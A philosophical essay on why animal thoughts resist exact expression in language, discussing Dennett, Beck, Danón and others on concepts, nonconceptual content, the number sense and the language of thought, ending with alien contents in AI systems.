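Dennett was answering an argument he considered persuasive but unsound. According to this argument, if dogs think, they must think particular thoughts, made up of particular concepts. A dog cannot think that its dish is full of beef unless it has the concepts of a dish and of beef, and many others, such as bucket, plate, cow and flesh. Nobody can say in English exactly which thought the dog has. So either dogs have no thoughts, or their thoughts are inexpressible and people can never know what they are.

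Dennett agrees that no sentence expresses the dog's thought, but he denies that either conclusion follows. The dog has its own ways of telling things apart, and these combine into "concepts" that may be quite unlike human ones. If researchers learned how these work, individually and together, they would know as much about the content of the dog's thoughts as anyone learns about another person's thoughts through conversation.

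Dennett thinks people find the argument tempting because they mistake a feature of language for a feature of all minds. "Chelsea Clinton's father" and "the president of the United States in 1995" refer to the same man in different ways, and a speaker can keep inventing such phrases forever, but a frog can do nothing comparable. He therefore sees no point in asking which of several English phrases for an insect matches the frog's way of representing it. He compares looking for that kind of exactness to reading poems through a microscope.

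Exact expression also matters less if one accepts Dennett's account of why people attribute beliefs. In his view, they do so to predict what something will do, by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. He calls this the intentional stance. To predict where a dog will dig, one has to know what its beliefs are about and, at least roughly, how it thinks of those things. When a theory calls for more detail, a researcher can describe how the dog tells things apart as closely as the theory requires. Dennett's claim that the dog's thought can be completely described is more plausible if it means that people could state any given fact about the thought's content, even if no one could finish writing them all down.

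### Three ways to describe a foreign concept

In a 1992 passage that Crelier quotes, Allen suggested starting from a human concept and specifying which links to other concepts to remove and which to add, until the result corresponds to the dog's concept. For "bone", one would remove the links to skeletons, organs and vertebrates, and perhaps add a link to a certain smell. Stich had used Fido's ignorance of such matters to show that "bone" is the wrong word for what Fido believes. On Allen's approach, the describer uses that ignorance to decide which links to remove.

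The remaining links cause some trouble because they lead to other human concepts. If the edited concept still has a link to "food", then "food" needs editing too, and so does "eat". The describer can stop this only by tying some links to things experimenters can observe, such as which objects the dog gnaws. Allen and Hauser (1991) looked at the kinds of behaviour that go with human concepts and asked whether they would justify attributing concepts to animals. Each edit would need evidence of that kind.

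Crelier divides indirect attribution into two steps, picking out a content and attributing it without the concepts used to pick it out. The division is analytical and doesn't imply that one step happens before the other. The speaker treats the first step as a hypothesis that later research may correct. Crelier points out that the fine distinctions in human language help here. A speaker who can distinguish a beef bone from a lamb bone and a strip of rawhide can also say that a dog treats all three alike.

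Crelier thinks people already do something like this without noticing. Someone who says that a scrub jay thinks the worms are fresh doesn't suppose that the jay knows anything about cooking or food chemistry, and listeners disconnect those ideas from "fresh" without being told to. He considers the report about as good an approximation as "Pedro thinks the cheese is fresh". That is generous, because Pedro, unlike the jay, can correct the report.

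Indirect attribution is also better at capturing what a thought is about than how the animal thinks of it. "The head of the bank" identifies the person the dog is excited about. But once the speaker adds that the dog has no concept of a bank, the listener no longer knows how the dog thinks of him, which might be by his smell or the sound of his car. If content includes the way a thing appears to the thinker, the attribution leaves part of the content undescribed.

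Danón's method is to describe such a thought by asking how two systems of representation differ, both in what they cover and in how they present it. Her model is a translator working on Aristotle's word "psyche". The usual translation is "soul", but Aristotle thought that plants have a psyche too. The translator can explain such differences one by one in a footnote.

Danón shows why the comparison has to run in both directions. When several female vervet monkeys were sitting together with their young out of sight, the biologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played one infant's screams from a hidden loudspeaker. The infant's mother tended to look or move towards the sound. The other females often looked at the mother, so they somehow connected that infant with that female. Saying they know she is its mother may credit them with too much, because they may know nothing about giving birth,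 or that a mother can adopt. The word "relative" is too general in one respect, because it covers more than mothers, and too specific in another, because it brings in the idea of shared blood.

The word "woman" doesn't have this problem when used to describe what the *Mona Lisa* shows. It leaves out nearly everything about her, but it is entirely correct. Danón doubts that a more general word would be entirely correct for the vervets. Someone describing their thoughts can still say that the monkeys pair females with infants much as people do when they use the word "mother", that nothing suggests the monkeys connect this pairing with birth, and that they might not pair a female with an infant she had given up to another.

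### Describing the dog's category for bones

Suppose researchers apply all three methods to Fido and report the following findings, which fit what Stich and Danón suppose about their dogs.

| | Fido | An adult human |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the category | A certain smell, hardness, a size he can carry | Also a drawing, an X-ray or the word "bone" |
| What it leads to | Gnawing, playing, burying, digging | Also making soup or calling a doctor |
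| What the thinker mistakes for a bone | Plastic with a soy coating | A good replica, until somebody explains the difference |
| Which inferences are missing | Any step from bones to skeletons, organs or vertebrates | None of these |

The second row needs conditions, since Fido does not dig every time he thinks of a bone. In the everyday psychology that Stich sketches, an animal deprived of food comes to want food, and beliefs combine with desires to produce new desires. A hungry dog that believes there is a bone in the yard will want to go there, while a dog that has just eaten may have the same belief and stay where it is. The description should therefore state what the category leads to when combined with various desires.

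To fill in the third row, researchers would try to fool Fido. Dennett thinks that anything able to recognise things can also misrecognise them, even at the simplest level. The brain's opioid receptors are there to accept the body's own endorphins, but morphine fits them too. Camouflage similarly exploits a flaw in how predators or prey recognise one another. The imitations that fool Fido would show which features he relies on.

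But in the third row, unlike the first, the researchers call the plastic bone a mistake, which assumes that Fido's category is supposed to exclude it. They would have some evidence for this if he gnawed the plastic for a minute, dropped it and ignored similar objects from then on. Crelier counts this sort of sensitivity to error among the signs that an animal has concepts. If Fido kept gnawing the plastic as happily as any bone, his behaviour would fit equally well with wrongly applying a category for bones or correctly applying a category for gnawable things.

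Anyone describing an animal's thought must also distinguish why the animal has a category from what the animal represents. Dennett's example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the eggs contain rivals for the food its foster parents bring, but the chick does not know this. Dogs may like bones because marrow helped their ancestors survive, which would explain why Fido has his category without being part of its content.

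A short description might be that Fido is digging for something he recognises by its smell and feel, expects to gnaw, cannot tell from a good imitation and does not connect with skeletons. Fido is not thinking this sentence, but it describes his thought more accurately than "Fido thinks there is a bone down there", and each part of it can be tested.

### Whether the thought must be propositional

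Every part of the description states a proposition, but Fido's thought need not have parts that correspond to the words. People describe photographs in sentences without supposing that a photograph contains nouns and verbs. Calling a state "propositional" can mean that people report it with a proposition or that the state itself is structured like a sentence, and the first does not imply the second.

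Philosophers who defend nonconceptual content make a similar separation. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, quote Bermúdez's definition, on which a state has nonconceptual content if one can attribute the content to a thinker who lacks the concepts needed to specify it. Gareth Evans introduced the idea in 1982, and Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, lists his reasons. Evans held that people share some basic ways of taking in information with creatures that don't apply concepts, and that perception provides the basis for judgements. He also held that people can perceive more differences than they have concepts for, and that their experience is richer than any verbal description of it.

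In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke proposed specifying such content by fixing an origin and axes on the perceiver's body, then stating, for each point in the surrounding space, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its colour, texture and orientation. Someone who sees a room in this way needs no concept of an axis or an angle. Only the theorist needs those concepts, just as only the speaker in Crelier's example needs the concept of a bank.

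It is harder to show that any actual state has content of this kind. One argument is that a dog looking at a mobile phone may have much the same visual experience as a person, although it has no concept of a mobile phone, so the experience does not require that concept. This does not show that the experience involves no concepts at all. Laurence and Margolis reply that it might still involve simpler ones, such as silver, shiny and rectangular, and that the dog might have those.

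They make the same objection to an argument from colour. People can distinguish millions of shades, but English has only about eleven basic colour words, and adding phrases like "lime green" still leaves most shades without a name. John McDowell, who thinks that all human experience is conceptual, answers that a person looking at a shade can form a concept as fine-grained as the experience by thinking "that shade". Sean Kelly objects that a white wall looks different in sun and in shadow although its colour is the same. "That colour" picks out the same white both times, so it doesn't capture the difference in how the wall looks.

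Roskies argues from how people acquire concepts. She imagines a novice and an expert tasting the same 1982 Château Petrus. The expert notices tannins, cassis and a hint of butterscotch, while the novice notices only a wonderful red wine. If experience could contain only what the taster already has concepts for, she says, the novice could never learn the expert's concepts by tasting, and all concepts would have to be innate. Her argument supports nonconceptual content in people as well as animals. A critic could reply that the novice builds the new concepts from simpler ones she already has, but would then have to explain where the simpler ones came from.

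Bermúdez's definition is coherent whichever side is right about experience, and that is enough for describing Fido's thought. A researcher can use concepts that Fido lacks to describe what Fido represents, and can state it in propositions without implying that Fido's representation has the structure of a proposition.

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked whether "nonconceptual" refers to a special kind of content or to a special kind of state with ordinary content. The answer affects whether the researcher is only describing Fido's thought or also expressing it. No sentence shares a special content, but if only the state is special, an English sentence might have the same content as Fido's thought, although Fido would hold it without the speaker's concepts. Stalnaker treats a content as the set of possible situations in which it is true. On that account, the thought that a triangle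 is equilateral has the same content as the thought that it is equiangular, so a sentence can match an animal's thought much more easily. The match is easier only because the account leaves out how a thing appears to the thinker, which is where Fido differs most from his owner.

### That-clauses as a scale of measurement

Some philosophers have compared propositions with numbers to explain how propositions can describe a mind. Robert Matthews's survey *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) traces the idea to work in the late 1970s and early 1980s by Paul Churchland, Hartry Field, Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson. On this view, "believes that it's sunny outside" works rather like "weighs 144 grams".

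Numbers can describe weights because relations between the numbers match relations between the objects. Let w(a) be the weight of object a. Then w(a) is greater than w(b) whenever a outweighs b on a balance, and the weight of the two together is w(a) + w(b). This does not imply that a stone contains a number. Similarly, propositions can entail or contradict one another, and these relations can match relations between mental states. If Fido believes that the bone is under the oak, he should not also expect it in the kitchen, and if he wants it, he should head for the oak.

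A scale also has features that correspond to nothing in what it measures. Twenty degrees Celsius looks like twice ten degrees, but on the Fahrenheit scale the same temperatures are 68 and 50, so the doubling comes from the scale. Likewise, the proposition that a bone is under the oak entails that part of a skeleton is under a tree, but nothing in Fido has to correspond to that entailment. Danón gives an example with negation. If one chimpanzee thinks that another outranks it, the proposition used to report the thought has an obvious negation, but only research can show whether the chimpanzee can think that the other does *not* outrank it. A good description therefore specifies which relations between propositions carry over to the animal.

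In *The Measure of Mind*, Matthews uses the comparison to argue against a widespread theory that believing something means having an explicit inner representation of it that plays a particular computational role in producing thought and behaviour. He argues that this theory has less support than its defenders suppose, and that it mischaracterises what cognitive scientists are doing when they attribute beliefs. One can accept the comparison without accepting these conclusions. A dog may well have inner representations that guide its digging, but the grammar of "Fido believes that p" is not evidence of what they are like.

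The comparison with numbers also cannot show by itself that a mind contains no sentences. *What Do Propositions Measure in Folk Psychology* (Weatherall, 1996) examines the argument that using propositions to report beliefs is no more puzzling than using numbers to report physical quantities, so we need not suppose that people think in an inner language. But physicists do explain why numbers suit temperature, by describing the motion of molecules. Someone could similarly explain that propositions suit human beliefs because people have sentence-like states in their heads. This explanation is less tempting for dogs, because propositions fit their states less well.

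Dennett thinks propositions measure beliefs less neatly than numbers measure weights, because there is no agreed rule for when two sentences state the same proposition. He compares propositions to dollars. A goat may be worth 50 dollars today, but there is no fixed answer to what that would have been in ancient Athens. People can still manage with rough attributions, as traders do with rough prices. But this roughness means that no single that-clause could completely describe what Fido thinks. A complete description would need many that-clauses, with notes on how far to trust each.

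A more radical possibility is that belief and desire are themselves products of the chosen scale, as "twice as hot" is. If so, even saying that Fido has a belief about the oak would partly reflect how people choose to measure him. Some facts would hold on any scale, for example that he digs in one place, stops when he finds the bone and searches elsewhere when he doesn't. Philosophers who think that animals really have beliefs need to show that the division between beliefs and desires also holds on any scale.

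### Whether a complete description leaves anything out

Dennett promises that a description of the dog's thought will give us as much knowledge as people get from conversation, and that nothing will be left over. People often leave a conversation with only a rough idea of what the other person thinks, so a careful study of the dog might well meet the first standard but not the second.

The second standard depends on whether a full account of how a concept works also describes its content. It does if the content is the concept's role, meaning what triggers it, what it leads to and how it connects with other concepts. But two researchers could have a full list of everything that makes a frog shoot out its tongue, including flies, fishing lures and ball bearings, and agree on everything the frog does, yet disagree about what it represents. One could say that the frog represents flies and is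 wrong about the ball bearings. The other could say that it represents small dark moving things and is right about them all. Fido's researchers might disagree about the plastic bone in the same way.

Dennett would say they are arguing about nothing, because they are forcing an English distinction on an animal that doesn't draw it. If he is right, the list leaves nothing out. But Danón counts him among the philosophers who attribute mental states to animals because it helps explain and predict what they do, without claiming that the animals have inner states with those contents. A realist like Bermúdez cannot dismiss the disagreement so easily. He might add facts about the frog's evolution, since frogs presumably evolved the reflex because it caught flies, not ball bearings. The cuckoo shows this is not enough, because an animal need not represent what its behaviour is for. A realist therefore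 needs a theory of content as well as a list, and until there is an agreed theory, nobody can tell whether a description is complete.

Dennett also needs a description that is about what the dog represents and that comes to an end. One could go on describing the *Mona Lisa*'s smile forever. The list of colours that Beck imagined would end, but it would not be about a smile. Similarly, a complete record of every nerve cell in a dog's brain would not be about what the dog represents.

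He has some reason to expect one if dogs draw fewer distinctions than English does, since a coarse category has a limited number of features to report. The argument from colour suggests the opposite for perception, since even people can perceive far more differences than they have words for, and a dog's sense of smell may be just as fine. Dennett admits that some species detect details that human senses miss, but he adds that people with instruments such as microscopes and gas chromatographs can make finer discriminations than any other animal. So a researcher who has no word for a smell might still measure which mixtures of chemicals the dog can tell apart, and report the results as precisely as she needs.

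Even a perfect description of Fido's thought would not amount to having it. His thought is about a hole in the ground and is false if somebody has taken the bone away, whereas the description is about Fido and stays true either way. A listener who hears that a bridge is closed comes to think that the bridge is closed, but someone who reads about Fido learns what he thinks without coming to think about the hole in the way he does.

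This is no objection to Dennett, who never said that a description would express the thought. A person can also know everything about the content of a thought that she cannot have. When Todd thinks "I am late", his colleague can know exactly whom the thought is about, how Todd thinks of that person and what he will do next, but if she thought "I am late", she would be thinking about herself. Few people would say that she is missing a fact about Todd's thought. If Fido's thought is out of reach in a similar way, Dennett can grant that nobody else can think it and still hold that a description could leave nothing out. The comparison is less convincing for the smell of the bone, because what the smell is like for Fido may be a fact that the description omits.

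## The view that nonlinguistic format is the obstacle

Dennett thought that English draws distinctions too fine for a dog's thought. Beck thinks the mismatch comes from how the thought is structured. Sentences are made of words, and in his view nothing in an animal's thought corresponds to words, so a sentence can only approximate the thought. The best-studied case is the sense of number that people share with many animals.

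### Beck's puzzle and four explanations

Beck's 2013 paper *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* starts from two claims that seem to conflict, both of which Crelier quotes. Beck's Realism is the claim that animals have inner representations with definite contents, and that these affect their behaviour. His Indeterminacy is the claim that people cannot currently characterise those contents precisely in words. Davidson would remove the conflict by rejecting Realism. Beck accepts both and asks why definite contents should be so hard to state.

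He considers four explanations: researchers have not had enough time, animals cannot talk, the contents are unfamiliar, or the format of the thoughts is not linguistic. His replies to the first two were discussed with Bermúdez's experiments. He answers the first by saying that forty years of research have brought little progress towards exact sentences. This reply is weaker than it looks, because hardly any researchers seem to have been looking for such sentences. Crelier points out that no study of animal memory has had the main aim of capturing a thought in a sentence, and that human psychology doesn't produce lists of such sentences either.

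According to Danón, Beck has two reasons for denying that unfamiliar content is the obstacle. First, people can master unfamiliar ideas by studying them, as physics students do, although Danón doubts that this always leads to an exact expression. Second, Beck draws on the psychologist Susan Carey, who gathered evidence that people are born with systems for representing things like physical objects and agents, and that other species share many of these systems. If a monkey and a human infant represent objects in much the same way, the monkey's contents are not foreign to people. Yet Beck thinks people also struggle to put their own early representations into words, which leaves format as the obstacle.

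### Why a difference in parts might matter

Beck supports the format explanation with W. V. O. Quine's thought experiment about translating an unknown language from scratch. If the translator knows only that speakers accept "Schnee ist weiss", the sentence could state any of countless truths. But if they also accept "Milch ist weiss", reject "Schnee ist rot" and say "Schnee!" only when there is snow around, the translator can guess what "Schnee" and "weiss" each contribute. Beck concludes that people can translate sentences largely because they can translate words. If an animal's thought has no parts that match words, the translator has no way to begin translating it.

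Danón uses an example in the style of Jerry Fodor to show how a sentence divides into parts. In "the tree shades the house", the words "tree", "shades" and "house" are meaningful units, but "tree ... house" is not. A picture has no correct division of this kind. However someone cuts a photograph, each piece shows part of the scene, and no piece serves as subject or predicate. The meaning of a part also depends on the whole picture, so a triangle can be a roof in one child's drawing and an ice-cream cone in another.

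However, a difference in parts does not by itself prevent translation. A ship can fly a single flag to signal that it has a diver down. No part of the flag stands for the diver, yet sailors can put the signal into words. Beck could answer that the flag has its meaning only because people agreed to use it in place of a sentence. That is true, but he still needs to show that format can affect content.

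In a later paper, *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, Beck (2023) distinguishes two things that "format" can mean, the structure of a representation's vehicle and the structure of its content. The vehicle is the medium that carries the content, such as ink, sound or the activity of nerve cells. The structure of the content should reflect general patterns in what the thinker can do. Beck argues that in the perception of quantities, the structure of the vehicle helps to explain the structure of the content.

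### How the number sense works

Most people can see at a glance that 30 dots are more than 20, but they have to count to be sure that 29 are more than 28. Psychologists attribute the quick judgement to a number sense, or approximate number system. It seems to use analog magnitude representations, in which some internal quantity grows with the number of things, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature.

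Clarke and Beck review the evidence in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*. In one experiment, six-month-old infants saw displays of 8 dots until they lost interest. Their interest returned when they saw 16 dots or 4, but not when they saw 12. Newborns who had heard a certain number of tones looked longer at displays with a different number of shapes. They could not have been comparing areas, since tones have no area. When experimenters joined pairs of dots with thin lines, adults judged that there were fewer items, and a small break in each line greatly reduced the effect. Since the breaks barely change the amount of ink, this suggests that the number sense responds to how many separate things there are.

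Some animal studies are less conclusive. Elephants chose the bucket with more sunflower seeds when they could smell the seeds but not see them, but Clarke and Beck object that the elephants may simply have followed the stronger smell. The evidence from monkeys is more direct, since some cells in their brains respond most to seven items, less to six or eight, and less still to five or nine. Kirschhock and Nieder (2023) found characteristic signs of a number sense in crows that had to produce set numbers of pecks, and suggest that one system handles both what a crow perceives and what it does.

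*Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation* (Halberda 2016) sets out the standard model. When a creature sees n items, its internal response follows a bell curve centred on n. The curve's standard deviation, which measures its width, is w × n, where w is the creature's Weber fraction. A smaller w means sharper discrimination.

Suppose the creature has to choose the larger of two collections, with a and b items. It gets one internal value for each and picks the collection with the higher value. If the two values vary independently, their difference has a mean of a − b and a standard deviation of w√(a² + b²). The creature chooses correctly when the difference has the right sign, so

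P(correct) = Φ( |a − b| / (w√(a² + b²)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a creature with w = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Numbers compared | Ratio | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 1.125 | 66% |
| 8 and 10 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 80 and 100 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 8 and 16 | 2 | 99% |

According to Weber's law, how easily two numbers can be compared depends only on their ratio. Comparing 80 with 100 is therefore no easier than comparing 8 with 10, although the difference is ten times as large.

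### Why "eight" and "about eight" both fail

Suppose this creature is looking at eight berries and its number sense responds in the usual way. The obvious word for what it represents is "eight", but the concept of eight gives no reason to expect the creature's pattern of errors. It chooses correctly between 8 and 9 in 66% of trials, and between 80 and 81 in only 52%. Someone who thinks of one pile as eight and another as nine can conclude at once that the second is larger, and be as sure of this as if it had sixteen. She also knows that 80 and 81 differ by one, just as 8 and 9 do.

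"About eight" is vague in the wrong way to capture the creature's thought. If someone thinks that there are about eight berries here and about nine there, that doesn't explain why they would be right 66% of the time rather than 55% or 90%. "Between six and ten" sets definite limits, whereas the creature becomes gradually less likely to confuse two numbers as the difference between them grows. "About eight" also contains the concept of eight. A person who can think that there are about eight berries can also think that there are exactly eight, and nothing in the creature's choices suggests that it can do the same.

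A psychologist could instead write "a value from a bell curve centred on 8 with a standard deviation of 1.6". This phrase fits the creature's performance only because it restates the model, and the creature presumably has no concept of a standard deviation. Like the list of properties P1 to Pn for Fido's bones, the phrase describes the representation without expressing it.

One could object that the argument confuses what the creature represents with how well it performs. A short-sighted person may often misread an 8 on an eye chart, but when she reads it correctly she thinks "eight" like anyone else. Halberda similarly thinks that the number sense represents numbers precisely, and that the width of the curve indicates how confident the creature should be in its estimate. If he is right, the percentages alone do not show that "eight" has the wrong content. Beck needs to show that the number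 sense and the word "eight" present the number in different ways.

### What the number sense represents

Clarke and Beck try to show this by distinguishing what the number sense represents from how it represents it. They argue that the number sense and number words both represent numbers, just as an analog watch and a digital watch both represent the time, but under different modes of presentation, also called aspects. In an example they borrow from Peacocke, someone can know the length of a piano in feet and inches, look straight at a wall and still not know whether the piano will fit along it. She thinks about and sees the same kind of property, length, but thought and sight present it differently.

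They attribute this difference partly to format, a step missing from the signal flag example. If content includes how a thing appears to the thinker, then "eight" can refer to the same number the creature represents and still fail to express its thought. The argument would not persuade Stalnaker, whose account of content leaves out how things appear to the thinker.

Several researchers deny that the number sense represents numbers. Carey argued that it is too imprecise to represent whole numbers, since it does not reliably distinguish eight from nine. Beck endorsed her arguments in 2015 but has since changed his mind. He and Clarke reply that someone can want a gold watch without knowing that gold has atomic number 79 or being able to tell it from fool's gold. People also see distances, although they can hardly tell 80 centimetres from 81.

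Their positive argument is that a number depends on what one counts as a single thing. The shoes in a cupboard have the same total weight whether one counts shoes or pairs, but there are twice as many shoes as pairs. When experimenters join dots with lines, they change what counts as one thing, and the number sense responds accordingly.

Clarke and Beck also propose that the number sense represents rational numbers, such as 3.5, as well as whole ones. Their evidence comes from experiments on proportions. In one, infants aged 10 to 12 months saw two jars of lollipops. One held 16 pink and 4 black, and the other held 24 pink and 96 black. An experimenter took one lollipop from each jar and hid the two in separate cups. Infants who preferred pink went to the cup with the lollipop from the first jar, although the second jar contained more pink lollipops. They might have been comparing areas of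 colour, but another experiment that controlled for area also found that infants notice changes in proportion. Some apes pass a version of the lollipop test. Clarke and Beck know of no evidence that the number sense represents irrational numbers such as √2, and they regard their proposal as provisional.

The reply *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS* (2021) argues that the number sense represents "pure magnitudes", quantities in general with no distinction between how many and how much. Clarke and Beck object that this leaves out the number sense's sensitivity to what counts as one thing. The reply denies that the objection has any force and claims that its hypothesis is more economical.

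The formula would predict the same choices whichever side is right. A description can therefore predict how often a creature will choose correctly without settling what the creature represents, which is the problem Dennett faced with the frog.

### The generality constraint

Beck has another argument that such representations lack a sentence-like structure, based on what Gareth Evans called the generality constraint. According to this constraint, someone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Beck's strict standard for having concepts is this ability to recombine, as with the dish of beef and the bucket of water.

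In his 2023 paper, Beck explains why philosophers connect this ability with sentences. It makes sense to choose a set of labels whose structure matches that of the things being labelled. Rational numbers suit temperatures, because there is a third temperature between any two, while whole numbers are enough for the players in a basketball team. Sentences suit thoughts whose parts recombine freely. If an animal's representations don't recombine in this way, sentences have more structure than is needed to label them.

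Beck argued in 2012 that analog magnitude representations do not recombine freely. Suppose a pigeon can represent that 40 pecks are fewer than 50, and that 38 are fewer than 47. If it did so by combining a concept of each number with a concept of being fewer, it could recombine them to represent that 47 pecks are fewer than 50. But Beck held that an animal cannot distinguish two quantities whose ratio is too close to one, so the pigeon would be unable to think this third thought even though it had all the parts.

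Halberda replies that no such cut-off exists. In a test with more than 10,000 people, accuracy declined smoothly as the ratio became harder and did not drop to chance. A pigeon in a classic experiment was right about 70% of the time when comparing 45 with 50. A Weber fraction of about 0.14 would produce that score, and the formula then gives about 62% for 47 against 50. Psychologists define a "just noticeable difference" by an arbitrary standard, such as success in 75% of trials, so it does not mark a real cut-off. In theory even a baby could do better than chance with 10,001 dots against 10,000. With a Weber fraction of 0.2 it would be right about 50.01% of the time, so an experimenter would need tens of millions of trials to notice.

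In 2023 Beck accepted that the ability to distinguish numbers declines gradually and in theory never reaches chance. He made this point against Peacocke's account of perception, but it also removes the premise about indistinguishable quantities from Beck's own earlier argument.

He could still point to other combinations. Clarke and Beck say that the number sense might enable someone to perceive some apples as seven in number, but not to perceive the number seven on its own. A person with the concept of seven can think that seven is odd, or that it is less than eight, without thinking of any collection. A pigeon whose number sense only assigns numbers to collections could not have those thoughts, however well it compared collections.

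Another reply to the 2012 argument, *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, grants that pigeons probably have no numerical concepts but argues that they could still have "numerical-ish" concepts, which represent amounts and do meet the generality constraint. On this view, pigeons' failure to think in numbers shows only that number words are the wrong words for their concepts, so the obstacle would be the content of their thoughts rather than the format.

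### Maps and baboon families

Even free recombination would not show that a thought is like a sentence. The American philosopher Elisabeth Camp made this point in 2007 by considering what it would be like to think with maps. People can reuse a map's symbols in new arrangements. Anyone who can draw a map with the church north of the bridge can draw one with the bridge north of the church. But an ordinary map represents this relation by the positions of the two symbols, without a separate symbol for "north of". Moving the church also changes its relation to everything else on the map at once, whereas someone with a list of sentences would have to correct many of them.

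Maps are also poor at representing some things that are easy to say. A map can't easily show that there is a spring somewhere in the hills without putting it in a particular place. Danón cites Camp for the claim that nonlinguistic formats have no way to represent "some" and "all". An animal that thought only in maps might therefore recombine places freely and still lack thoughts that every speaker has.

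Camp applied the idea to baboons in 2009. Female baboons belong to families, and every member of one family may rank above every member of another. Cheney, Seyfarth and their colleagues played recordings in which a lower-ranking female seemed to threaten a higher-ranking one, who screamed. Listening baboons reacted more strongly when the two females came from different families than when they came from the same one. They seemed to combine what they knew about rank and kinship, and Cheney and Seyfarth took this as a sign of language-like thought.

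Camp answered that a branching diagram could also represent the rankings. The families would appear in order of rank along one level, with their members in order below them. Such a diagram has reusable parts and a hierarchy, but it can only represent relations of this kind, so it could not include, for example, the fact that the river is high.

Camp's proposal shows how a sentence can be true of an animal's representation without matching it. One can read off the diagram that a certain female outranks another, along with many similar facts. A sentence stating one of these facts gives only part of what the diagram represents, and a complete list of such sentences would still separate facts that the diagram presents together.

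### Evidence for sentence-like thought in animals

In an ancient story associated with the Greek philosopher Chrysippus, a hunting dog came to a place where three paths met. It sniffed two of them, found no scent and ran down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that its prey took one of the three paths and, since it took neither of the first two, must have taken the third. This reasoning uses "or" and "not", which are hard to put into a picture.

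Psychologists test a simpler version by hiding food in one of two cups and showing the animal that one cup is empty. Choosing the other cup proves little, because an animal could do so just by avoiding any cup it has seen to be empty. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey suggested that the animal could instead treat each cup as a possible location of the food and then rule one out.

A task with four cups is more informative. The experimenter hides one piece of food in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then shows that A is empty. An animal that just avoids the empty cup has no reason to prefer B to C or D, so it should choose B about a third of the time. An animal that works out that the food must be in B will choose B more often, since C and D each have only an even chance of holding food. Mody and Carey found that children succeed from about the age of three. In 2019, Irene Pepperberg and colleagues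 reported that a grey parrot called Griffin succeeded, and in 2021, Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported that baboons did too.

These results count against the idea that animals can do no more than avoid empty cups, but they do not show that the animals have inner words for "or" and "not". An animal could assign each cup a probability of one half. When it saw that A was empty, it would raise the probability for B to one and leave C and D unchanged. A mental map with a probability attached to each location could represent this.

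In 2023 Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended the language of thought with a much wider range of evidence, drawn from research on perception, infants, animals and adult reasoning. They list six properties of a language of thought: it has separate parts, these parts stay the same when they change roles, it has a structure like that of subject and predicate, it has logical operators such as "not", its representations can enter into many kinds of inference, and their content is abstract. They accept that minds also think in images and other formats.

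If they are right about animals, Beck's explanation covers fewer cases than he supposed. Beck notes that even animals like Sarah never mastered syntax that three-year-olds pick up easily, but an animal might find human grammar hard to learn and still have some sentence-like thoughts.

A sentence-like format also would not guarantee that English sentences could express what an animal thinks. A jay might have an inner word that it combines with others as freely as people combine theirs, but that groups things in a way no English word does. People would then still not know how to put the jay's thought into words, even though Beck's obstacle would be gone.

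### Danón's dual explanation

Danón argues that some mismatches between words and animal thoughts are due to the format of those thoughts, and others to their content. To separate the two, she assumes that animals think in nonlinguistic formats and asks what difficulties this alone would cause.

One problem is that a sentence suggests further thoughts that the animal may be unable to have. Suppose a dog sees that another dog is about to attack it. If we report that it perceives that the other dog is angry, we may assume that it has a general representation of anger and could apply it to a cat or a person. But the dog may be responding to one particular combination of posture, sound and smell, no part of which means "angry" on its own. The chimpanzee's thought about its rank raised the same problem with negation.

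Such errors concern what the animal could go on to think, so they need not matter to someone who only wants to say roughly what it is thinking now. Danón argues that if format were the only obstacle, people should be able to find general words that describe animal thoughts as safely as "woman" describes the *Mona Lisa*.

Danón's example of ground squirrels suggests that they cannot. The squirrels recognise rattlesnakes and know where it is most dangerous to meet one, how long a burrow stays risky and how to drive a snake away. Yet the word "rattlesnake" seems to attribute too much to them, since it implies a limbless reptile. The more general "predator" does not help, because it implies an animal that hunts and kills animals of other species. Danón concludes that the mismatch here comes from content, because the squirrels divide up the world differently. She found the same problem with "relative"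 for the vervet monkeys.

She also answers Beck's point that people share many contents with animals, arguing that people can share a content with a monkey without having a word for it. Infants represent objects as solid things that cannot pass through one another. Adults may learn to think of matter as made up of particles, which conflicts with that early picture. If words get their meanings from concepts that people acquire later, monkeys and humans can share a content that human language does not express. Contents can also differ when the format is the same. A physics professor and a new student may have very different concepts of time, although both reason about it in sentences.

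Danón presents the dual explanation as tentative, and her comparison with the portrait may make the contrast look sharper than it is. "Woman" fits the *Mona Lisa* well partly because the painter and the viewers already had that concept. If an automatic camera photographed a rattlesnake in the grass, human viewers would say that the photograph shows a snake, but it is less clear what it would represent to a squirrel that could recognise the image. If the safe general word depends on who is using the picture, the portrait does not show what difficulties format causes by itself.

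The number sense is a better test than the portrait, because no human viewer supplies the concept. If Clarke and Beck are right, "number" applies to what a pigeon represents as fully as "woman" applies to what the portrait depicts. Even then, no number word presents the number the way the pigeon's number sense does, a difference they attribute largely to format. But if the pigeon represents pure magnitudes, "number" is too specific, as "predator" is for the squirrels, and even Beck's best example of a difference in format is partly a difference in content.

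## The view that some minds may hold contents no human language has

The ground squirrels Danón discusses recognise something in a rattlesnake that no English word fits, but they still sort things into kinds, as people do. Other minds might differ from ours much more. Philosophers use the term "alien contents" for contents that humans do not or cannot express, and several take their examples from artificial systems, since a machine need not work like any animal's brain.

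### What an alien content might be

Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers feed medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and other information into an AI system, which picks out what it treats as the crucial factor. It gives some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as examples. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, in which case people only lack a name for it. Or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

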